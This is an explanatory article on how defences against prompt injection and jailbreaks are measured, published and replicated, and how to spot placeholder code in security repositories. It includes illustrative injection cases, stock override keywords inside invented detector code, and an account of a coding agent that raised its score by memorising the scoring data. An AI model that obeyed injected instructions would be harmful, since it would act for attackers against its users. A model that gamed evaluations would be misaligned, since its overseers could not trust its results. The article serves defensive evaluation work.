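# AI security defences published before they are tested: placeholder code, early preprints and independent replication

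## What a defence claims and how its performance is measured

A defence is a method for stopping some class of attacks on an AI system. It may be a filter that screens what reaches a model, a training procedure that changes how the model responds, or a restriction on what the model may do with the tools it controls. Researchers often release a defence as a code repository together with a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. Some defences are released before anyone has measured whether they work, and some releases contain placeholder code for part of the mechanism that the paper describes. To judge such a release, a reader needs to know which attacks the defence is supposed to stop and what evidence would show that it stops them.

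### Three kinds of attack

The adversarial example, the oldest of the three, is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against such inputs, mention an attacker who wants a self-driving car to misread a road sign. Formally, an altered input x′ is usually defined as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from the original input x, under a chosen measure, is at most some small number ε. Under one common measure for images, no single pixel may change by more than ε.

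A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a letter of false accusations to someone's employer, but write it when the user, who is the attacker in this case, presents the request as a scene in a story.

A prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker, who is usually someone other than the user. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that summarises product reviews. A hostile reviewer adds a line telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and call the product very bad, and the model does so in its summary. Prompt injection is more dangerous with agents, which are models that can call tools such as an email account or a file system, because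 an injected instruction can cause the agent to send a message or delete a file.

### Three fractions

A claim that a defence works has two halves: attacks mostly fail, and ordinary use goes on much as before. Three fractions cover both.

- Attack success rate = attacks that achieve their goal ÷ attacks attempted
- False positive rate = harmless inputs blocked ÷ harmless inputs tested
- Retained usefulness = harmless tasks completed with the defence ÷ harmless tasks completed without it

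In an invented example, a team tests a filter for an email assistant on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, each with a task attached. Without the filter, 300 attacks succeed and the assistant completes 450 of the harmless tasks. With the filter, 40 attacks get through, of which 25 succeed and 15 fail because the model does not follow the injected instruction. The filter also blocks 20 harmless messages, 18 of which the assistant would have handled correctly.

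| | No filter | Tested filter | Filter that blocks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 300/500 = 60% | 25/500 = 5% | 0/500 = 0% |
| False positive rate | 0/500 = 0% | 20/500 = 4% | 500/500 = 100% |
| Retained usefulness | 450/450 = 100% | 432/450 = 96% | 0/450 = 0% |

The filter in the last column rejects every message, so its attack success rate is zero, but it is useless. Milder versions are easy to build by accident. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule that blocks any request to delete a file, which stops attacks that destroy data but also stops people from deleting their own files. When Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested published agent defences in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, most of the inspection-based ones had false positive rates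 of about 10%. An attack success rate reported alone doesn't show how much of the protection comes from refusing legitimate work.

Even a 4% false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false. If one message in a thousand is an attack, 100,000 messages contain 100 attacks, and the tested filter flags 92 of them. It also flags 4% of the 99,900 harmless messages, or 3,996, so about one alarm in 44 is real. Jia and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms can lead operators to abandon a detector.

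Retained usefulness must be measured separately because it cannot be inferred from the false positive rate. Ji and colleagues found that one defence, Task Shield, raised many false alarms but only slightly reduced the agent's usefulness, because it responds to a suspected attack by steering the agent with a further prompt and letting the work continue. Several teams have measured usefulness by asking a strong model whether the defended system's answers are better than those of a reference system. Jia and colleagues object that the defended and undefended systems can score alike on this test while both answer badly, and they recommend scoring answers against known correct ones.

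### What counts as a success

Two teams can compute the attack success rate in different ways. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, divides the number of jailbroken conversations by the total number of conversations. Other studies count goals, giving an attacker several tries at each harmful request and marking the request as broken if any try succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate how much this changes the rate. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and ninety tries per request, the same defence has an attack success rate of 1% by the first method and about 60% by the second.

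A person or program must also decide whether each response counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreak methods against three open models and scored the results in several ways. Requests translated into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when the scorer only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when another language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The team read a set of 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which explains part of the gap. A lax scorer makes a defence look worse than it is, while a scorer that misses real successes makes it look better, an error the defence's developers have less reason to notice.

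Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate a test produces as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under stated conditions. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and each measures its own quantity properly. For example, success rates of 5% against one defence and 40% against another are not comparable if one team allowed a single try and the other allowed ten.

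### What a small test can establish

The measured rate is an estimate, and its margin of error depends on the size of the test. For the invented filter, 25 successes in 500 attacks give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.4% to 7.3%. Smaller tests give much wider intervals. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes an experiment on a small open model with 24 samples for each combination of attack level and safeguard, and its intervals extend up to about 20 percentage points either way.

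People are most likely to be overconfident in a defence when no attack in a test succeeds. Suppose a team makes 50 independent attempts against its defence and all of them fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^50. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so a true rate of nearly 6% is still compatible with the result. Statisticians approximate this calculation with the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about 3/n after zero events in n independent trials. Here that is 3/50, or 6%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 attempts with no success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, warns that observing no harm in a trial does not show that a treatment causes none.

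The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a 0% attack success rate across 400 evaluations, which gives an upper bound of 0.75% if all 400 are independent. But they cover 55 distinct attack types, and if variants of one type tend to succeed or fail together, the effective number of trials is closer to 55 and the bound closer to 5.5%. At most 30% of the attacks succeeded against the undefended systems in the same study, so most of the attempts would probably have failed without a defence, which also makes the 0% rate weaker evidence than 400 evaluations would suggest.

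Even with a bigger sample, the rule of three describes only attacks drawn at random from the same pool as the test, and an attacker does not draw at random. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an adversary who searches for it may find it right away.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

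A static test uses a fixed set of attacks that were not designed to beat the defence being tested. Most published evaluations are static, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). Ji and colleagues list the three main static collections for prompt injection against agents, which contain 629, 1,054 and 2,040 test cases. These collections need few resources to run and let different teams use the same test cases.

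An adaptive attack is designed or optimised with knowledge of the defence. The attacker studies how the defence works, tries to get round it, and revises the attack after each failure. Automation alone does not make an attack adaptive. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that many teams run a general-purpose attack algorithm from earlier work unchanged, which tests the defence only against an attack that was not designed for it. Their own adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences they tested, though most of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

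Carlini and colleagues call success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". That seems right, because a static test can show that a defence doesn't work, but a good score shows only that those particular attacks fail. Ji and colleagues defend testing with ready-made attack templates on the ground that real attackers usually have little computing power and little knowledge of the system they target. That may well describe much of what a deployed product meets from day to day, but it fits badly with a defence whose code is public, since anyone can read how it works. Security engineers have also long assumed, under Kerckhoffs' principle, that the attacker knows the design and lacks only replaceable secrets such as keys.

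### Reproduction, replication and re-evaluation

A second team can check a published figure by reproducing it or replicating it. Reproduction means obtaining the reported result with the authors' own artifacts, which are the code, data, models and scripts that accompany the paper. Replication means obtaining the result with the second team's own implementation or data.

Sources use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) describes a 2011 workshop where two consecutive speakers gave them contrary definitions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society whose conferences award badges to papers that pass such checks, has used both sets of definitions. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two, after discussions with a standards organisation, to match usage outside computing. The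 archived page for the old scheme, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), now contains both senses. Its definition of reproducibility has the second team use the authors' artifacts, but its text for the "Results Reproduced" badge rules them out. The US National Academies distinguish the terms by the data used. As *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) summarises their definitions, reproducibility involves the original data and code, and replicability involves collecting new data. Especially with older papers, it is safer to look at what the second team did than at the word on the badge.

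A third kind of check for defences is re-evaluation, in which another team tests the same defence with new or stronger attacks. The result can contradict the original figure even if nobody made a mistake. For example, a second team might rerun the original 50 static attacks and again find a 0% success rate, get the same result after rebuilding the defence from the paper, and then design an adaptive attack that succeeds four times out of five. The reproduction and the replication confirm that the original figure was correct for the original test, but only the re-evaluation measures how well the defence works against an attacker who has read the paper.

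### From claim to evidence

A defence has to go through four steps before there are good grounds for relying on it: a described design, code that implements the design, a measurement of its performance by its authors, and a measurement by others. Any of these steps can be missing or incomplete.

The design should come with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues note that without one, a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, "protects agents against prompt injection" becomes testable when narrowed to "keeps an attacker who controls the text of incoming emails from making the assistant forward a message". The mechanism described may still be the wrong one for achieving this.

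The code may do less than the paper describes. For example, a paper can describe a detector that scores every email for hidden instructions, while the function with that name in the repository returns the same score for any input. This code runs without errors, but running it doesn't test whether the described detector works.

At the third step, a figure that looks like a measurement may be partly an assumption. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* compares several combinations of defences, and for those that include a detector it assumes that the detector catches 60% of attacks, because nobody had measured the real rate. The paper states this openly, but a reader who copied only the resulting percentages would mistake an assumption for a finding. More often, researchers do measure performance, but they use a test that is too small or static, or they don't count the harmless inputs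 that the defence blocks.

Measurement by others also has limits. Attackers who step outside the stated threat model may learn something useful, but, as Carlini and colleagues insist, they have not broken the defence, because its claims do not cover that case. One successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim of full protection, while a failed attempt shows only that the team did not find a way through with its methods and budget.

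## Publishing a defence before testing it: what a repository, a preprint and a DOI certify

Authors can publish a defence after any of these steps, including the first. A team with only a described design can put it in a public repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site, write it up as a preprint, and obtain a DOI for either. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent identifier that makes a document, dataset or piece of software citable and findable. When authors deposit code or a preprint themselves, the checks mostly concern the form of the deposit and the account it comes from. Readers may still take the DOI as a sign that somebody has checked the work, because peer-reviewed journal articles have DOIs too.

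### From a tagged release to a DOI

Zenodo, a general research repository at the physics laboratory CERN, can archive code directly from GitHub. Authors set up the connection once. They log in to Zenodo with their GitHub account, authorise Zenodo to use it, and switch on the repository they want to archive, which must be public, according to GitHub's *Issuing a persistent identifier for your repository with Zenodo*. This also installs a webhook, an automatic message that one website sends to another when a particular event happens (UC Santa Barbara, 2025). A release then goes through four steps.

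1. The authors attach a tag such as "v1.0" to one state of the code and create a GitHub release from it.
2. GitHub packs the files as they stood at that tag into an archive file and alerts Zenodo through the webhook.
3. Zenodo creates a record, which is a public page with a title, authors, a description and files, and stores the archive file there.
4. Zenodo registers a DOI for the record through DataCite, an organisation that provides DOIs for research outputs.

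Zenodo handles later releases the same way automatically, according to its *Enable a repository* page. It can take the title, authors and other details from either CITATION.cff or .zenodo.json in the repository. If both files are present, Zenodo ignores CITATION.cff, according to *Describe software*, so a name corrected only in CITATION.cff won't be corrected in the record.

Zenodo gives the first release of a program two DOIs, a version DOI for that release only and a concept DOI for all versions together. Each later release gets its own version DOI. In the example in Zenodo's *What is DOI versioning?*, the DOI for version 1.0 ends in 60943, the DOI for version 1.1 ends in 800648, and the concept DOI ends in 705645. Zenodo deliberately leaves version numbers out of the DOIs, so a reader has to open the record to see what a DOI covers.

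Someone who tests a defence needs to cite the DOI of the version they tested. Suppose a filter's developers measure an attack success rate of 5% on version 1.0, then make the filter less sensitive in version 1.1 to reduce false alarms. A second team attacks version 1.1, succeeds 20% of the time, and cites the concept DOI, which covers every version. Readers can't tell whether the second team had better attacks or a weaker filter. The version DOI would have let readers download the files that the team tested. Other repositories may handle versions differently, since DataCite's *Best Practices for DOI Registration* advises that a minor version may not need a new DOI, even when it corrects errors or adds files.

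Even files with a version DOI can change shortly after publication. Since December 2025, Zenodo has allowed users to change or delete a record or its files for 30 days after publication without approval, according to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025). After that, a user who wants to delete a record has to give a short justification, which Zenodo's support team reviews. A deleted record leaves a "tombstone" page, so that citations still lead somewhere. Zenodo also displays a checksum for each file, a short string calculated from the file's contents. A tester who notes the checksum can check later whether the file has changed.

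Publishing a preprint is usually simpler, because the authors upload a PDF and fill in the details by hand. The DOI then covers only the PDF. The authors can rewrite or delete the code in a linked GitHub repository while the DOI continues to lead to the same text. An archived GitHub release is also incomplete if the code downloads a model or test data from elsewhere, because the archive file doesn't include them. A reader who wants to check a defence therefore needs to look at the list of files in the record, since the DOI alone doesn't show which parts of the work it preserves.

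### Checks along the way

When a GitHub release fails to reach Zenodo, the cause is usually missing or invalid metadata, the descriptive details that accompany the files, according to *Why does my GitHub release fail with an error?*. An error in the CITATION.cff file can stop a release, and so can a missing grant number if the record belongs to a project in Zenodo's collection for EU-funded research. None of the causes Zenodo lists concerns whether the code runs.

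DataCite requires only six pieces of information for a DOI: the identifier itself, the creator, the title, the publication year, the publisher and the type of resource. None of these shows whether the resource works, so even a detector that returns "safe" for every input can have a DOI.

According to *How does Zenodo deal with spam?*, Zenodo uses human moderators and an automated system that approves, moderates or blocks users based on heuristics, open data sources and machine-learning models. It may also keep a user's records out of search engines until it has safelisted that user. According to *What can I do to avoid spam detection?*, depositors are less likely to be flagged as spammers if they use specific titles and give real names, affiliations and researcher identifiers. The page also mentions that a large amount of spam comes from accounts with generic email providers. These signals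 probably help separate researchers from spammers, but they could also make the system more likely to flag an independent researcher who uses Gmail and has evaluated a defence carefully than a university employee who has tested nothing.

Zenodo's human moderators are not experts in the fields they moderate, and Zenodo says they cannot evaluate scientific quality. In *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*, it says that it "does not assess the scientific correctness or quality of submissions" and leaves that job to peer reviewers and expert communities. The content it excludes includes advertising, personal diaries, malicious links and records that contain only an abstract. Zenodo handles disputed or possibly false claims from real research through a separate procedure, and may remove them or label them with links to any existing peer reviews. It is cautious about removing such work because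 research can include speculative ideas that later turn out to be wrong, and a broad ban could discourage people from publishing them. This policy is sensible for a repository, but it means that a record may be unrefuted only because nobody has examined it.

Zenodo's rules on AI-generated material come closest to a check on evidence. An earlier version of *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* mentioned only very low-quality or machine-generated content that could not count as research. The newer version excludes AI-generated content without a verifiable basis in human research, such as unsupported findings presented as empirical results. *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* adds that depositors are responsible for errors an AI tool introduces and should disclose substantial use of such tools, although failure to disclose is not in itself a reason for removal.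 A preprint that reported an invented success rate for a defence would break these rules, but a moderator would find it hard to tell from a PDF that no experiment had produced the figure.

Some parts of Zenodo have stricter procedures than those for ordinary records. Under the EU Open Research Repository's *Curation policy*, every submission to that collection goes through automated checks for compliance with the policy, and then either a project community or Zenodo staff review it. Curators may also remove records they consider to be of insufficient quality. However, reviewers are still assessing a deposit, and they can do so without running any attacks against the defence.

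A Zenodo DOI is good evidence that a record exists under a given title and that a citation will keep leading to it. Together with the version DOI and the checksum, it is also good evidence of what the files contained. This evidence helps anyone who wants to test the defence later or establish who proposed an idea first. Beyond that, under Zenodo's *Terms of Use v1.3*, the content is offered "as-is" and users are responsible for how they use it.

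### Designs published without results

The DOI doesn't show whether a defence has been tested, so readers have to rely on what the authors claim and what they offer in support. In the most modest early releases, the authors present a design and state that nobody has yet shown it works.

*Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS)* (Wanger, 2026) is version 1.1.0 of a specification for controlling what AI agents do with their tools. In most current systems, according to Wanger, the agent composes an action and a security layer decides whether to block it. Under OATS, the agent can only fill in the blanks of a fixed form. For example, a form for looking up a network address would have one blank, which accepts only a valid address. The runtime, the software that carries out the agent's actions, checks the entry and builds the command from a template. A separate policy engine, which the language model cannot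 influence, then decides whether the action may go ahead.

Wanger writes in the abstract that rigorous evaluation is still under way and that readers should take the document as an architectural contribution "rather than a fully validated system". The abstract also mentions that Symbiont, a runtime whose operation informed the design, has run for about eight months. This suggests that someone can build and operate such a system, but it does not measure security, because eight months without a known break-in could mean that the controls stopped every attack or that nobody made a serious attempt.

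Some of the claims in OATS don't depend on attack statistics. Wanger proposes to write the runtime so that the compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable application, rejects any version in which an action could skip the policy check. A reviewer can verify this property by inspecting and compiling an implementation. But the property only guarantees that the check takes place, and the policy may still reach the wrong decision. Wanger's example is an agent that is allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, and leaks the file by doing one after the other. OATS deals with this by tracking the agent's earlier actions in the session and applying rules to combinations of actions. Only a test can show how many leaks such rules catch and how much legitimate work they interrupt. Wanger seems to accept this, since the specification contains a framework for that evaluation.

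A release can also state in advance which results would count against the design. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for financial firms whose security analysts work with AI agents. Each request carries a "Security Context", a data object that records the request's organisation and user and the tools and documents it may use. The runtime is meant to check this object at eight points, including document retrieval, tool calls and memory access, and to refuse any request without one.

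The team does not claim to have validated the system in production and reports that it has not yet carried out its evaluation plan. The researchers intend to install a small version on one workstation, feed it synthetic and anonymised emails, alerts and vulnerability lists, and run six tasks. They will repeat the measurements with at least three model set-ups, one of which is a stub that returns prepared answers. The plan also sets pass criteria.

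| Question | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Does the system refuse requests outside the permitted scope at every checkpoint? | 100% refused, and every refusal logged |
| Can the same task start from any entry point, such as an alert or a schedule? | At least 95% of runs completed |
| Do the claims in a report trace back to evidence? | At least 90% of claims supported |
| Can staff find the cause of a failed task from the log? | Under 5 minutes on the test scenarios |

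A system that refused every request would pass the first criterion but fail the second, so the team could not succeed by building the useless filter from the invented example above. Publishing the thresholds also makes it harder to lower them unnoticed once the results are in.

But even a perfect result would leave one important attack unmeasured. The Security Context stops requests that go beyond the permitted scope, such as an attempt to read another organisation's files. If a hostile email causes the agent to misuse a tool it has permission to use, the request is within scope and passes the check. Fatouros and colleagues acknowledge this and assign such prompt injections to additional detectors and human review. But none of their pass criteria is an attack success rate for prompt injection, so the full plan could succeed without showing whether those layers work. The results may also never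 be published, because the team plans to release them alongside "any future systems-paper submission", and there might be no such submission if the design did badly.

### Figures from the authors' own tests

Other early releases include their authors' own measurements. *How Secure Are Production AI Agents?* (2026), a Zenodo preprint by an independent researcher, begins with an audit of 16 open-source agent projects, which produced 87 security findings. It then proposes AgentImmune, a filter that combines more than 425 pattern-matching rules with several statistical signals, such as sudden changes in writing style. The main test used 534 samples from four sources not used to develop the filter.

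The results use three standard measures for detectors. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). AgentImmune's recommended setting had no false positives, so its precision was 100%. Its recall was 94.5%, which means it missed about one attack in eighteen, and its F1 was 97.2%. Some of the missed attacks might have failed anyway.

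Taking the samples from sources that the developer had not used was good practice, because a rule written for a particular example will catch that example. The test produced no false positives, but under the rule of three, zero false positives among 534 harmless inputs would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.56%. The actual bound is higher, because some of the 534 samples were attacks. At 0.56%, false alarms would outnumber real ones about six to one in the earlier example of 100,000 messages. The filter may well do much better than that, but this test is too small to show it.

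A second test, with 80 cases based on the audit's own findings and aimed at the 16 agents, gave an F1 of 85.4%. Since AgentImmune is a defence for agents, this score is probably more relevant to its purpose than the 97.2%. It is also hard to interpret alone, because the same F1 could describe results that an operator would treat very differently. The filter could have raised no false alarms and missed a quarter of the attacks, or caught every attack with about a quarter of its alarms false, or something in between.

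Both tests are static, but AgentImmune's rules are public, according to the preprint, so an attacker could rephrase an instruction until no rule matched. The preprint describes all data and code as publicly available, but the Zenodo record contains only a 1.2 MB PDF. Anyone who wants to reproduce the figures has to get the data and code elsewhere, and the record's DOI does not guarantee that those versions produced the figures.

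Early releases can also contain a demonstration that is too small to yield a meaningful rate. *Zero-Trust for Agents* (Bouzoukas, 2025) proposes giving agents narrow, short-lived permissions, stopping suspicious actions automatically, and keeping logs that nobody can alter. The preprint has a DOI and includes a "micro-evaluation" with known prompt-injection patterns. The abstract presents this as a demonstration of how the design contains attacks, but gives no attack success rate. Its suggested performance indicators include the percentage of actions that the controls stop or hold for review, the completeness of the logs, and the time staff need to override the agent. These would help an operator run the system, but the percentage of stopped actions counts blocked attacks and obstructed work together.

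### A precise figure without an open test

Releases are hardest to assess when they give a precise figure that readers cannot trace to a test. Viorazu (2025) proposes a defence against prompt injection, TCCP, in the Zenodo preprint *Theme-Content Consistency Protocol*. TCCP compares what an input claims to be (its theme) with what it does (its content), and rejects the input if they don't match. For instance, if a request for a poem also contains an order to reveal the system's hidden instructions, its theme is poetry but its content is an attempt to take control.

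Viorazu also wrote a post about TCCP for LessWrong, an online forum with many discussions of AI. In it, Viorazu argues that the defence works by definition, because an attacker who keeps theme and content consistent is making a legitimate request rather than an attack, and TCCP detects the inconsistency if the attacker doesn't.

Both halves of this argument have problems. An input can be consistent and still be an attack. An email that says "please send this month's invoices to our new accountant" is openly a request to forward documents, and it is harmful because the sender has no right to them. The argument also depends on TCCP recognising every inconsistent input, which a test would have to establish. According to the post, TCCP needs no infrastructure beyond a principle defined at system level. This suggests that the language model itself does the comparing. If so, an attacker could try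 to mislead it about the theme as well. Harmless inputs can also look inconsistent, such as a request to translate a text that contains commands.

The post gives TCCP's false positive rate "in practice" as below 0.1%. By the rule of three, Viorazu would need about 3,000 harmless inputs, none of them blocked, to support that figure. Over the twelve months of observation that the preprint describes, that is about eight a day, which one person could manage. But somebody would also have had to decide which inputs were harmless, preferably without knowing whether TCCP had blocked them. Neither the post nor the description on Zenodo gives the number of inputs or explains how anyone classified them. Neither gives an attack success rate either, so even if the false positive rate is correct, TCCP might block hardly any attacks.

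Viorazu also claims that the quality of the model's answers improved by 25–35%. The post says that TCCP "was associated with" this improvement, while the Zenodo description presents it as an effect of TCCP. The post's more cautious wording fits an observational study better, because over a year a user may learn to write clearer requests and a provider may replace the model with a better one, and either could improve the answers. To isolate TCCP's effect, Viorazu would have to compare the same model's answers to the same requests with and without TCCP.

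The Zenodo record, dated 15 December 2025, contains one PDF of 478 kB. It has no separate data or code files, although the post mentions Python examples in the paper. Such examples can help a second team build and test its own version of TCCP, but checking the 0.1% figure would require the record of a year's inputs and decisions.

### What the rejection on LessWrong means

LessWrong rejected the post under a rule against work that is "LLM generated, heavily assisted/co-written, or otherwise reliant", according to an automated notice. In a note at the end of the post, Viorazu says that Anthropic's language model Claude co-wrote it to help with clarity and organisation, and that the theory and research are Viorazu's own. If so, the filter applied the rule correctly, because the rule covers co-written text regardless of where the ideas came from.

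The rejection is not evidence that TCCP fails. The notice contains no objection to the comparison of theme and content, the twelve-month study or the false positive rate. The rule would also have excluded a careful experiment with 10,000 inputs if an AI tool had helped to write it up, and it would have allowed a post with the same unsupported figure if a person had written every word. A forum may still have good reasons for such a rule, because language models have made plausible technical prose very easy to produce, and volunteers or a small staff cannot test every claim. Authorship may therefore be a workable way to decide which posts deserve readers' time, but a rule that improves the average post is little help in judging the claim in a particular one.

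Zenodo's policy, by contrast, allows AI tools to help with writing as long as people did the underlying research. It asks depositors to disclose the help, which Viorazu did in the record's description. Zenodo could therefore give the proposal a DOI and LessWrong could reject it without the two sites disagreeing about whether it works. Neither site ran the defence on any input, so neither the DOI nor the rejection is evidence of whether TCCP works.

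## Placeholder implementations and how to recognise them

A placeholder implementation is code that stands in for a component without doing what its authors say the component does. Programmers write placeholders routinely, often for good reasons. For example, a team can build an email assistant before its detector exists by giving the rest of the program a stand-in to call. The evaluation plan by Fatouros and colleagues includes a stub with prepared answers so that the team can test the runtime without a live model. Placeholders become a problem when readers mistake them for the finished component, or when a figure in the paper depends on them.

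Whether code is a placeholder depends on the description as well as the code. AgentImmune's pattern-matching rules are not a placeholder, because the preprint describes them as rules. They would be a placeholder if the preprint had described a trained neural network instead. A trained network that misses half of all attacks is a working component that performs badly, not a placeholder.

### Kinds of placeholder

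All the code in this part is invented. The simplest placeholder is an empty function.

```python
def scan_email(text):
    """Detect hidden instructions with the trained model."""
    pass
```

In Python, a function containing only `pass` does nothing and returns `None`. If an email scanner is left unfinished in this way, and the program blocks an email only when the scanner returns a positive result, every email gets through. Programmers can prevent this by making unfinished functions raise an error, which stops the program instead of letting the email through.

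Some functions return an answer, but always the same one.

```python
def classify(text):
    return "safe"
```

This detector does not change the attack success rate. Its false positive rate is 0% and its retained usefulness is 100%, so a team that tested it only on harmless messages would get perfect scores.

A keyword list can stand in for a trained classifier.

```python
def neural_detector(text):
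    words = ["ignore", "override", "system prompt"]
    return any(w in text.lower() for w in words)
```

Running this function a few times may not reveal that it is a placeholder, because it responds to its input and catches the most obvious attacks. Its name makes the problem even harder to notice, since a reader who skims the code will see `neural_detector` and move on.

Code can also simulate the reply of a language model.

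```python
def ask_model(prompt):
    # TODO: connect to the real model
    return "I can't help with that."
```

If the test counts every refusal as a failed attack, this function produces an attack success rate of 0% on any set of attacks without calling a language model.

Scores and results can be random or hard-coded, meaning that the programmer typed them in.

```python
def risk_score(text):
    return random.uniform(0.05, 0.30)   # the filter blocks above 0.50
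ATTACK_SUCCESS_RATE = 0.02              # goes into the results table
```

The random score changes from message to message, so the output looks like a working detector's, but the score never reaches the blocking threshold. The constant in the last line would appear in the results table whatever happened in the test.

Finally, some code looks complete but has never run.

```python
def load_rules(path):
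    with open(path) as f:
        return json.read(f)   # the json module has load(), not read()
```

Python looks for `read` only when it executes that line, so the file loads normally and the error appears when someone calls `load_rules`. An error like this is good evidence that nobody ran the function in its published form, although the authors may have run an earlier version.

### A perfect score from a keyword list

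In another invented example, a paper describes a trained classifier for prompt injections, but the repository contains a list of ten phrases. The team tests this filter on 100 emails it wrote, each containing one of the phrases, and the filter flags them all. A colleague who has not seen the list then rewords the attacks, keeping each request the same, and collects 200 harmless emails, including a few security newsletters that quote typical attacks.

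| Test set | Flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks containing the filter's own phrases | 100 | 100% recall |
| The same 100 attacks, reworded | 12 | 12% recall |
| 200 harmless emails | 6 | 3% false positive rate |

The filter was certain to detect 100% of the attacks, because the team selected them by the same rule that the filter uses. Testing more attacks of this kind would not help, since each would also contain one of the ten phrases.

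A mixed test set makes the problem harder to see. If a share s of the attacks contains a listed phrase and the filter catches 12% of the rest, its recall is s + 0.12 × (1 − s). With s = 80%, that is 82.4%, which looks like a decent but imperfect classifier's score. With s = 10%, the same filter scores 20.8%. The published figure depends mainly on what share of the attacks the team wrote with the list in mind.

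The drop shows that the 100% result doesn't hold for reworded attacks. It doesn't prove that the code is a placeholder, because a real classifier can also do worse on reworded attacks. A reader has to open the file to check whether it is one.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, can produce a similar result without anyone planning it. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which two agents started from a blank stub and tried to improve a score on recordings of Quran recitation. One kept to general solutions even when they lowered its score. The other raised the score however it could, including by memorising the data used for scoring. Each agent behaved the same way in all its runs. Only testing on data kept out of the process could show which improvements were real. In such a test, a program the process produced did about ten times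 better than the existing one.

### The IntegrityVerifier in BioDefense

BioDefense, a published proposal for defending systems built on language models, contains a real example of a placeholder implementation. One of its components, `IntegrityVerifier`, checks a language model by asking it for an HMAC, a short code calculated from a message and a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can recalculate the code and compare. An attacker might record a correct answer and send it again later (a replay). To prevent this, systems of this type give each message a nonce, a value that should be valid only once. A reader can see several problems in the code without running it.

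The code calls `hashlib.hmac`, which does not exist in Python's standard library. HMAC is in a separate module called `hmac`. Unless something else in the program adds the missing name, the call will fail when Python reaches it. As with `json.read`, this suggests that nobody ran the verifier in its published form. The repair is small, since `hmac.new(key, message, hashlib.sha256)` performs the calculation.

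According to a comment in the code, it protects against replay, but it never discards a nonce after use. An attacker who recorded a nonce and its correct answer could apparently submit both again and pass the check. This is also easy to fix, by deleting each nonce the first time it is submitted.

A harder problem is that the language model has to compute the HMAC itself, from a key in its prompt. With SHA-256, a common hash function, even a short message takes four passes through a procedure with 64 rounds of bit operations, and one wrong bit changes the result completely. A model without a calculation tool would almost certainly get it wrong, so the verifier would reject models that nobody had attacked. With a tool, a correct answer would show only that the tool works and has the key. Even a correct calculation by the model itself would prove little, because a model following an attacker's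 instructions still has the key in its prompt.

BioDefense acknowledges that an attacker could extract the key, which is a useful warning not to rely on the check. On this reading, the verifier is a placeholder for an integrity check. Two small repairs would make it run and reject replays, but a weakness in the design would remain. These problems don't show whether BioDefense's other components work.

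### Disclaimers and withheld material

CaMeL, Google researchers' defence against prompt injection, is a useful test of the definition because its repository comes with strong disclaimers. A model turns the user's request into a small program before it sees any untrusted material. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text in a hostile email can't add new steps. According to SourcePulse's *camel-prompt-injection*, a third-party summary of the repository's README, the code is for reproducing the results in the paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the interpreter may contain bugs and may not be fully secure, and the researchers plan no maintenance or support.

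Despite this disclaimer, CaMeL's repository is a research implementation and not a placeholder. It contains the interpreter, which is the component the paper describes. The command for starting the program includes an option for running attacks, so a second team can produce results with it. The disclaimer still matters a great deal because the security of the design depends on the interpreter, and a bug there could let an attacker through even if every figure in the paper is reproducible.

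Incomplete releases raise a different difficulty. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) proposes a defence for open-weight models, which anyone can download and edit so that they stop refusing dangerous requests. The defence trains a model so that, after such an edit, many of its answers to these requests contain errors that would make the instructions fail. Russinovich tested eight models, and seven met criteria that he had registered beforehand. After the edit, 51–90% of the seven models' answers to dangerous requests contained such an error, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for edited models without the defence.

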